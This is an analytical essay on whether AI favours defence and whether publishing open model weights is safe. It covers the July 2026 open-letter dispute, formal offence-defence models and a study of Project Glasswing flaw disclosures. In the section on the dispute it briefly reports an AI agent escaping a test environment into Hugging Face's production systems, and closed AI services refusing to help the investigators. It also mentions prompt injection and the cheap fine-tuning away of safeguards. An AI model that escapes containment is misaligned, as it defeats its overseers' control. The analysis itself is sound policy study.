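# Does AI favour defence, and is it safe to publish model weights if it does?

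## What does it mean to say that AI favours defence?

Many AI capabilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, but it also helps an engineer fix those flaws first. Some researchers and companies hold that AI favours defence, meaning that the engineer gains more from such a model than the criminal does. Some of them conclude that developers can safely publish powerful models for anyone to download.

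A person's view on whether AI favours defence need not decide their view on publishing a particular model. They may think that attackers gain more from AI in general and still see no harm in publishing a weak model. Or they may think that defenders gain more on the whole but object to publishing a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

### Weights, open models and closed models

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model handles language, code or images well. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) likens them to dials that shape a model's output. Anyone who has the weights has the product of an expensive training run. They can run the model on their own machines and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new data.

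A closed model is one whose weights stay on the servers of its developer or a partner. Users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares using a closed model to renting a car without the right to look at its engine. The developer can also monitor how customers use the model, refuse some requests and cut off customers who abuse the service. Most versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models.

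"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. These omissions do little to prevent misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and repurpose it. Licences do little to prevent misuse either. Meta's terms forbade military use of its models, but the paper cites allegations that they were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

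Publication is also permanent. Supporters and critics of open weights both accept this, but they disagree about what follows from it. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot recall the weights or see what anyone does with them. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply fine-tune away many of the developer's safeguards, such as trained refusals of dangerous requests.

### Dual use and the offence-defence balance

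A dual-use capability is one that serves both attack and defence. The clearest recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners. In announcing that programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. The company stressed that the same skill makes such a model dangerous in the wrong hands and useful for finding and fixing flaws. There is no obvious way to train a model for defence alone, since attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws.

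The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and of defending against them in a given domain. The term comes from the study of war, and scholars have several theories of what sets the balance. The balance in software may differ from the balance in biology. Because the balance concerns effort and cost, a defender can do well without stopping every attack. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes an example in its post *The zero-days are numbered*. Its engineers long regarded it as unrealistic to eliminate exploits (working methods of attack through a flaw), so they aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

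### Three claims in one phrase

"AI favours defence" can mean at least three things, and people who use the phrase often slide from one to another. Suppose that a single number, B, measured the defenders' advantage in some domain, positive where defence is easier and negative where attack is easier. No such scale exists, but the symbol helps to keep the claims apart:

- Defence is ahead today: B is above zero now.
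- AI shifts the balance towards defence: B is higher with AI than it would be without it.
- Defence wins once both sides have mature AI: B ends up above zero, whatever happens on the way.

None of these implies either of the others. If B was −5 before AI and is −2 with it, AI has shifted the balance towards defence, but attackers are still ahead. If B was +4 and AI has reduced it to +1, defence is still ahead even though AI has helped attackers more. And B could fall from zero to −3 for some years before settling at +3, in which case defence would end up ahead after a period when attackers were.

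Writers on Mythos Preview have made or denied all of these claims within a few weeks of one another. Mozilla described the contest so far as a draw, which implies that defence was not ahead, but hoped that the balance would eventually favour defenders, who "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. (His title uses "zero-day" loosely, for any flaw that the developer did not know about. In the stricter sense, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers already exploit when it becomes publicly known.) *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicts that defenders will gain the upper hand in the long term because flaws will be easy to identify.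 Anthropic's own researchers seem to have thought that the transition might favour attackers but that defenders would benefit more in the long run, according to a summary of their technical post by the news aggregator daily.dev.

What counts as evidence depends on which claim is being made. A year of successful attacks is evidence against the claim that defence is ahead today, but only weak evidence against the claim that mature AI will favour defence. That second claim is difficult to test because models keep improving and nobody has said how to tell when one is mature. To test whether AI has shifted the balance, we need some idea of how attackers and defenders would have fared without it. Timing also matters for policy, because even if AI favours defence in the long run, attackers could have the advantage in the years just after a developer publishes a model's weights.

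Defence-dominance is the claim that a capability helps defenders more than attackers once both sides have it. That last condition is easy to overlook. Mozilla's engineers used Mythos Preview to clean up Firefox when Anthropic had withheld the model from the general public. Their success shows that a defender with a strong model and a head start can do a great deal, but not how the same engineers would have done against attackers with the same model, which is the question open release raises.

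### The earlier form of the argument

Meta made the case for open release first, on somewhat different grounds. In early 2023, according to GZERO Media, Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, proposed releasing its language model openly. Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might exploit it, but Mark Zuckerberg sided with LeCun. In January 2024, TIME asked LeCun what would happen if attack proved stronger than defence. He answered that the systems of that time gave no real help with biological weapons. He called future systems "a different story", and wanted progress on them to be as open and as fast as possible so that bad actors would always trail behind: "it's my good AI against your bad AI." Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, as excerpted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*, makes a similar argument. If everyone has models of about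 the same generation, governments and large institutions can keep bad actors in check because they have more computing power. LeCun relied on the good side being faster and Zuckerberg on its having more computing power, so neither needed the technology itself to favour defence.

### The dispute of July 2026

The later dispute arose after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. This open-weight model came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was already weighing action against Chinese laboratories, and some officials talked of restricting open-weight models more widely. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published on 22 July, described the two leading American developers as taking the same side against open-model advocates.

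Two days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted an open letter to Washington. Reports differ on who signed it and when, mostly because the list kept growing. The copy dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Palantir. Shivam counts the chipmaker AMD among the launch signatories, but AMD appears only on a later list. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Raymond (2026), in the Japanese news report *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り*, put the number at around 50 by 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's copy of the same letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, but Anthropic is not among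 them.

Much of the letter is about economics: cheaper access for start-ups and universities, more competition, and customers who do not depend on a single supplier. On security, the signatories conceded that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them and nobody can easily trace or reverse the modified versions. But they argued against prohibition because attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Open models, they wrote, broaden defensive capability and let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. They added that closed models are not safe by default, since intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few closed models would make each a single point of failure. These arguments rest on an analogy with open-source software,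 where, the signatories argued, transparency has proved more secure than secrecy.

Nvidia followed the letter with the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition with more than 30 other companies that builds and shares security tools. Google and OpenAI did not join. The alliance's favourite example came from earlier that month, when an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main host for open models. According to Nvidia's account, as reported by Shivam, closed AI services could not distinguish the investigators from the attackers, and so refused to help with some of the investigation. Hugging Face reportedly used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The episode is decent evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier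 can switch off. We can learn little from it about how often they do, because it is one intrusion and the account comes from an interested party.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July in an Anthropic post, *Our position on open-weights models*. He agreed with the letter's economic points and said his company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. But he thought open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, because safeguards are hard to apply to them, nobody can monitor their use, and a release cannot be undone.

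Amodei disagreed with the letter. He did not accept that publishing weights must make safeguards easier to build, or that wide access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence against the virus would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production, as that best case.

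He asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), though these two measures concern competition with China more than the balance between attack and defence.

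The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. The signatories wrote that defenders need models as good as the attackers' models, and that open weights put such models in more hands. This could be true even in a domain where attackers gain more from AI, since a defender without the tool would be worse off still. Amodei was answering a stronger claim, that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories never wrote this, but many readers will have taken it from the letter, and its comparison with open-source software encourages that reading. Amodei did not assert the opposite, but called it at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the question before each release.

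Each side also had money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei granted that a ban would shield American developers from competition but denied that this was his aim. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Fortune (2025) recalls Zuckerberg's remark that Meta's business does not depend on selling access to models, so publishing them costs Meta less than it would cost a rival. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they do not show which side is right.

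### The argument in four premises

The letter's signatories asked governments not to prohibit open weights. They did not claim that every open release is safe, and nobody in the dispute set out the steps that would lead from "AI favours defence" to that conclusion. Written in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. With equal access, AI helps defenders more than attackers.
2. Publishing the weights gives defenders access that they can use.
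3. The protection arrives in time and reaches those who are exposed to attack.
4. The worst harms that remain are tolerable, and society can recover from them.

Therefore, open release is safe.

The first premise, defence-dominance, is that defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same model. It does not consider which side has more money, staff or computing power. Someone who shares Zuckerberg's confidence in the resources of governments and large institutions could cite those resources as further support, but that would be a different claim.

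The second premise is that defenders can make use of published weights. A hospital benefits from them only if it has the hardware to run the model, or a supplier who does, and people who can act on what the model finds. The Hugging Face investigators had both. The signatories assumed that many other defenders also have both, or soon will, when they wrote of vulnerabilities that many teams discover and repair.

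Schneier's condition is a version of the third premise. The patch lag is the delay between discovering a flaw and installing its fix on the systems in use, and during that time a defender who knows about the flaw is still exposed to it. According to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 post, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched at that point. In biology, the corresponding delay lasts from when a new disease is recognised until enough people have a vaccine or a treatment. The premise also covers reach, because the people who receive protection first may not be the most exposed.

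The fourth premise concerns the cases where attackers succeed, while the other three concern whether defenders come out ahead. It requires the resulting harm to be both bearable and reversible, since a harm can be bearable without being reversible. A company can often restore encrypted servers from a backup, but no one can bring back the people a pandemic has killed. "Safe" in the conclusion therefore means that the harm left after defenders have done what they can with the model stays within limits a society could accept, not that there is no harm.

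Zuckerberg's essay also contains a shorter argument for open release that does not need the four premises. He argues that a model should be compared with what people can already find through a search engine, and that a model which adds nothing to that does no new damage. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools allow, and it works equally well whichever side AI favours. The four premises matter for models that do add something. Amodei's virus is such a case, and it bears on three of them. If he is right about biology, attackers there gain more from equal access, protection takes years to arrive, and many people do not recover from the harm in the meantime.

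## What decides which side gains more from a capability?

If attackers and defenders receive the same AI model on the same day, which side gains more depends on the domain, especially on how many weaknesses there are to find, whether anyone can repair them, and how long repairs take. Most of the theory on this question is older than current models, and some of it began as theory about armies, but it still helps explain why reasonable people expect opposite effects from the same technology.

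### More effort on both sides

Scholars of war have often expressed the offence-defence balance as a ratio. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, objected that a fixed ratio implies the amounts themselves make no difference, so $6 million would just defeat $2 million.

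The amounts spent matter, as a border wall shows. A wall along half a border does little because attackers can go round it, so a defender who doubles the spending and closes the gap gets far more than twice the protection. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but left the Belgian side open, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

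They made a similar model for software. A program contains N flaws. Attackers have enough effort to find A of them and defenders enough to find D, and each side searches at random, regardless of what the other finds. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have missed it. As long as A and D are no larger than N, the expected number of useful flaws is

S = A × (N − D)/N

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders put equal effort into finding them. If each side finds one, attackers can expect to have 0.9 flaws they can use, since the defenders have probably found a different one. This figure rises to 1.6 if each side finds two, and peaks at 2.5 if each finds five. It then falls to 1.6 at eight each, and to zero at ten each, when defenders have found them all. In this model, growing capability favours attackers until defenders have found half of the flaws, and defenders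 from then on.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it wherever defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and a fully covered point is safe. Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred. To prevent this, the defender would have to fill the sky so densely that no path to the ship remained, and interceptors that close together would get in each other's way.

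In the software model, AI that finds flaws acts like extra effort by both sides, so it should help attackers up to some point and defenders beyond it. Garfinkel and Dafoe added that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts do, which would favour defenders by leaving attackers with fewer flaws that defenders haven't found. They therefore called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but thought defence would clearly benefit in the long run if tools ever let defenders find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

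It is hard to know where on the curve a piece of software lies. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so extra searching by defenders hardly reduces the number attackers have. A 2017 RAND study supported him, though not conclusively. We should expect so little overlap early on the curve, when both sides have found only a small share of the flaws. Mozilla hopes that defenders can now win decisively, which in effect assumes that Firefox is close to the other end.

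### Equal speed and a slow fix

The model leaves out the patch lag because it treats a flaw as harmless as soon as defenders find it. In a comment on Tabarrok's essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), a reader posting as finm suggested that such delays could start to matter when both sides are fast, though they hardly mattered when both were slow, but was not sure they would.

An example shows the mechanism. It is only an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. Attackers find a given flaw at an average rate of a per year and defenders at a rate of d. AI multiplies both rates by k. The patch lag is L. The chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is in place is then

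a/(a + d) + [d/(a + d)] × (1 − e^(−kaL))

The term a/(a + d) is the chance that attackers find the flaw first. It does not contain k, because speeding up both sides equally does not change which side is likely to find it first. The rest of the formula is the chance that defenders find the flaw first but attackers also find it before the fix is in place. This part depends on k, because AI has made the attackers faster but not the fix.

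Suppose a is 0.1, d is 0.3 and L is 0.1 years, or about five weeks. Defenders are then three times as quick as attackers to find the flaw. Without AI (k = 1), attackers find it in time in about 26% of cases. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, that rises to 32%, and if it makes them a hundred times faster, to 72%. Better searching by defenders would not solve the problem, because attackers at k = 100 would find 63% of flaws during the five weeks even if defenders found every flaw the instant it appeared. But if fixing speeds up by the same factor as searching, the chance stays at 26% whatever k is. At k = 100, this would require defenders to get the fix onto every machine in about nine hours.

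So by this measure an equal speed-up favours attackers unless fixing speeds up too. But it also shortens the time for which attackers can use a flaw, because defenders find it sooner, and by that measure it favours defenders. Counting flaws they never find as zero days, attackers can use a flaw for about ten months on average at k = 1, 41 days at k = 10 and 22 days at k = 100. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years is therefore worse off when everyone is faster, while a criminal who needs one afternoon to encrypt a hospital's servers is better off.

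### Whether the flaws run out

The formula covers a single flaw, but a software company has to worry about all of them. Suppose that an old program has ten flaws and nobody adds any more. At k = 1, attackers find two or three flaws before they are fixed, and defenders take nearly ten years to fix them all. At k = 100, attackers find about seven, but defenders fix the last flaw after about ten weeks, leaving nothing to find. Someone studying this program would conclude in the first month that AI favours attack, but a year later that it favours defence.

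If programmers keep adding ten flaws a year in new code, attackers get to 2.6 of them each year at k = 1 and 7.2 at k = 100. If AI also helps programmers write more code, they may add more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition for a lasting defensive advantage was that defenders find flaws faster than new ones appear. In this example, defenders at k = 100 find each new flaw within 12 days on average, but the delay in fixing still leaves most of the flaws open to attackers for a time.

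If a program has so many flaws that neither side can find more than a tiny share, (N − D)/N in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula is close to one, and attackers can still use almost every flaw they find. Marcel D, another commenter on Tabarrok's essay, reached the same conclusion with a simple simulation of attackers and defenders searching a grid. On an endless grid, multiplying both budgets would help only the attackers, because the defenders would almost never check the same squares. On a tiny grid it would make no difference, since both sides find every flaw anyway and only the order matters. Marcel D warned that the simulation was crude and might contain bugs, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

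Developers can also check code before they ship it, when attackers cannot yet use its flaws. Suppose developers search for a time T before release, at the same rate as the defenders in the example, and fix whatever they find. A flaw then survives the check with probability e^(−kdT). If T is five weeks, 97% of flaws survive at k = 1 but only 5% at k = 100. The table shows the chance that attackers find a given flaw before its fix is in place, using the same invented numbers.

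| Speed-up (k) | Fix always takes five weeks | Fixing speeds up by k as well | Five-week check before release, then five-week fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| 10 | 32% | 26% | 24% |
| 100 | 72% | 26% | 4% |

If developers check their software before release, the speed-up that helped attackers now helps defenders, even though fixes are as slow as before. But the check doesn't protect software people already use. It also relies on attackers later searching with a model no better than the developer's. If a much stronger model comes out a year after release, attackers can use it to look for what the weaker one missed, and the developer has to repeat the check.

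### What publication adds

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides have the same tools. When a developer is deciding whether to publish something, it also matters who would have had it anyway. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Other teams published similar models and defended themselves with arguments from computer security, saying that malicious actors could easily build their own models and that defenders needed to study the threat. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks when such arguments are sound.

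Publication does little for attackers who would have discovered the knowledge alone or who are too unskilled to use it. The people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researchers release. A paper with a new insight helps skilled groups that had not thought of it, while model weights help people who could not afford to train the model. It is therefore a mistake to consider only the most capable states, which might have managed on their own.

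Researchers often argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted them to ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is sensible for a field that can agree on a norm, but less helpful to a developer whose rival has already published, since withholding its own model would not make the rival's unavailable.

Defenders, too, gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the defender against misuse on platforms such as Facebook would often be the company itself, which employs many AI researchers and might well have made the discovery first. A warning also does little good if everyone already knows about the danger.

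Defenders then need a fix that works and that reaches the people at risk. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks, it usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, there was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks building by building. Some viruses have no vaccine. Nuclear engineering is the most lopsided case, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

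Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse often resembles the locks more than the software, because it exploits the way people live. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit or would want to. Software that detects fake speech might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would cause false alarms and reduce privacy. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that filtering out the articles their detector caught left a set that was harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

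Their argument is most convincing for impersonation and fake text. It is less convincing for a model that finds software flaws, because the remedy is an ordinary patch. But publishing such a model is different from disclosing a single flaw. A researcher usually warns the vendor before telling the public, so the vendor has time to fix the flaw. Publishing the model's weights gives everyone the means to find many flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

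### Why models differ from open-source software

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to the models themselves. They accepted that opening up ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers, but doubted that this holds for highly capable models, partly because faults in a model are harder to repair. Engineers do not understand these models well enough to find the source of many failures. Some faults, such as bias, come from the training data and may be impossible to remove completely. Models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Developers have no reliable way to make the model tell these instructions from genuine ones.

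Repairs to models also spread less well than repairs to ordinary open-source software. People who build on open-source software often fail to install updates, even though the updates protect them. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability, including for a crime, has a reason to keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues overstate Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion when they report it as saying that open publication will probably favour attack as models become more capable. Seger and colleagues do call the conclusion tentative, and they add that the balance will vary with the model, its use and which components the developer releases. They themselves claim that opening up AI helps attackers more, relative to defenders, than opening up software does. This could be true even if some open models help defenders on the whole.

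These arguments weaken the comparison with open-source software in the open letter of July 2026, but not the letter's other main argument, that defenders need strong models of their own. When a company opens its source code, outsiders can inspect the program that attackers want to break into and help to repair it. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect the model, but that does not repair a hospital's booking system. To do that, defenders have to use the model to find flaws in the booking system, and attackers can use it for the same purpose. The argument that defenders need strong models is about this kind of use, so it does not depend on the comparison with open-source software.

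### One balance or many

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same model can favour attack in one domain and defence in another. They list six factors that affect the outcome: what a system can do, who has access to it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has and what kind of society it enters. Most of these can help either side. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could help people find new treatments but also design harmful agents. If anyone can download a language model, more people can use it to moderate content and more can use it to spread disinformation. The list is useful for assessing a model, but it gives no weights to the factors, so assessors cannot use it to work out which side the model favours.

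Corsi and colleagues suspect that attack often has a natural advantage, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design the networks, can watch what happens on them and can recover from an attack. Some of the opposing arguments come close to describing the same fact in two ways, since attackers need only one success but may have to penetrate every layer of defence to get it.

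Lohn does not add these up into a verdict, and thinks defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. It could be measured by spending, damage, the power to coerce other countries, or even the inconvenience of remembering many passwords. The measurements are poor. Lohn and colleagues earlier found estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differed by six orders of magnitude. The balance also depends on who is involved, since a large bank can pay skilled defenders to keep watch day and night and a small firm cannot. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, goes further and calls the existence of such a balance the first misconception about it.

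Lohn thinks the useful question is how AI will change B, the defenders' advantage, and how to increase B further, which is worth doing whichever side is ahead now. This focus on the change in B more than its level suits a developer deciding about a release, who can affect only the change. The level still matters for safety, because defenders can gain ground and remain far behind. Lohn expects AI to improve some aspects of cyber defence and worsen others, and describes the individual assessments as preliminary.

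### Does the balance ever change much?

Tabarrok doubted that new technology shifts the balance as much as these theories suggest. He observed that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, but hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. Armies went from swords to airstrikes between 1400 and 2013, yet the rate of death in war, though it varied wildly, showed almost no long-run trend. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to be different bears the burden of proof.

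His explanation was that attackers are usually defenders too. An invader has to defend what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security. In a 2024 essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, he added that targets spend more on stopping a new weapon when it threatens more of value. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier.

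Several critics objected to his evidence. Ben Stewart, in a comment on the first essay, gave examples of technologies that do seem to have shifted the balance, such as cannons, which ended the advantage of castles, and machine guns and barbed wire, which helped defenders in the First World War. He also argued that deaths in war depend on too many other things to be a good measure of the balance. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, made the same point and noted that strong defences can even increase deaths by making wars longer. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an argument that easier conquest may prevent some wars, because it may make their outcomes harder to predict and so deter cautious leaders from starting them. The trend in deaths could therefore stay flat even if the balance shifted a lot.

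O'Keefe also observed that the worst wars had become deadlier since 1600. A commenter replied that this may only mean that more of the world now fights at the same time, and O'Keefe accepted the point. His objection that a people wiped out by a stronger neighbour gains nothing if the balance later returns to normal is harder to answer. He was thinking of AI systems that might turn on humanity, but the objection applies to any irreversible harm.

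Wei Dai and David Manheim both pointed out an exception to the idea that attackers must also defend. Someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to defend. Manheim thought that if Tabarrok had explained the past correctly, this was a reason to worry more about AI and biology. Gwern added that the absence of such attacks so far is weak evidence, because fewer than ten states have ever been in a position to consider the most extreme nuclear weapons, and they had no sane use for them.

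Tabarrok's case is still a fair reason to doubt that AI will give attackers a lasting advantage in conflicts between states or large companies, which both attack and defend and usually survive to adapt. It is much less reassuring about lone attackers, or about the period before spending adjusts. Another commenter, johnburidan, agreed that an equilibrium eventually comes but asked how long it would take and "what mischief is caused in the meantime". A navy can usually pay for a countermeasure to a new weapon, if one exists, but a small hospital may have to wait until the price falls.

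## Has AI helped cyber defenders?

AI has helped large software companies find far more flaws in their own products. The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. It is much less clear whether the extra discoveries have prevented any attacks. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects still have no known fix.

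### Who got the model

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve partners, counting itself. They included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, which together produce much of the software that other organisations depend on. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, got access at the same time. Partners could use the model to search their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

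Companies under Chinese or Russian control could not join Glasswing, because Anthropic bars them from all its models. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used this exclusion to estimate the effect of access to Mythos Preview. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. His data came mainly from the software industry's public register of disclosed flaws. He identified the flaws that attackers had used from catalogues kept by the American government's cybersecurity agency and by the security firm VulnCheck.

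Mosk's method, called difference-in-differences, asks whether the firms with access changed more than the firms without it. His main equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws published in a firm's products in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed every firm's figures that month. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than those of the Chinese firms. Mosk estimated β at 0.784, which means that disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms (e^0.784 is about 2.2). Before the launch, a Glasswing firm had disclosed 29 flaws in an average month, so the increase is about 36 flaws a month for each firm.

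Many of the additional flaws were serious. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet without an account roughly doubled. AI tools are especially good at finding errors in how a program handles memory, because these errors make the program crash, which confirms the flaw. But disclosures of other kinds of flaws rose at least as much, including missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm.

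The firms also don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and flaws that had waited more than three months did not become more common. This is good evidence, but not proof, that most of the flaws were new discoveries, because a firm that finds a flaw itself may reserve the identifier only when the fix is ready.

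### How much of the rise was due to the model?

The comparison is valid only if disclosures by the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, and they differ from the Chinese firms in many ways. Five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the flaws in the Chinese group. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what they may share abroad.

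If the Chinese authorities had tightened these rules in April 2026, the Glasswing firms would have looked better for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk found no sign that they had. After the launch, published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193, and more independent researchers received credit for finding them. He could not rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of public databases altogether. The study uses Russian firms only as an additional check because the nine in its sample had just ten published flaws between them.

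Mosk also varied the comparison in several ways. The table converts his estimates into percentages.

| Comparison | Change in disclosures by Glasswing firms |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | +119% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | about +90% |
| Chinese firms, with firms that disclose many flaws counting for more | +211% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for a separate rise from February 2026 | +63% |
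| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | −3% |

The imaginary launch is reassuring, because a method that found an effect where there was no programme could not be trusted. The two smallest positive estimates cast some doubt on the headline figure. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview that was available to the Glasswing firms but not to the Chinese firms. Mosk estimated a separate rise from that month at 57%, which left 63% for Mythos Preview. However, some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the February figure probably includes some of its effect.

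The 40% estimate is also statistically weak, and there are two reasons to think it is too low. First, it covers only the first two months after the launch, when the Glasswing firms' lead over the Chinese firms was also modest. Second, some of the 26 comparison firms may have had the model. According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), Cloudflare, one of the comparison firms, had found 2,000 bugs with it. Cloudflare publishes too few flaws to affect the result much by itself, but others in the group could have been among the 40 or more organisations that Anthropic did not name.

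Flaws credited to the Glasswing firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month, as we would expect if the model was responsible. But this accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from individual researchers outside the firms, who did not have the model, rose from 11 to 33. Better public AI tools may explain some of this, or the publicity may have led more people to look for flaws. Most of the additional outside reports came from people with no credited flaws in 2024.

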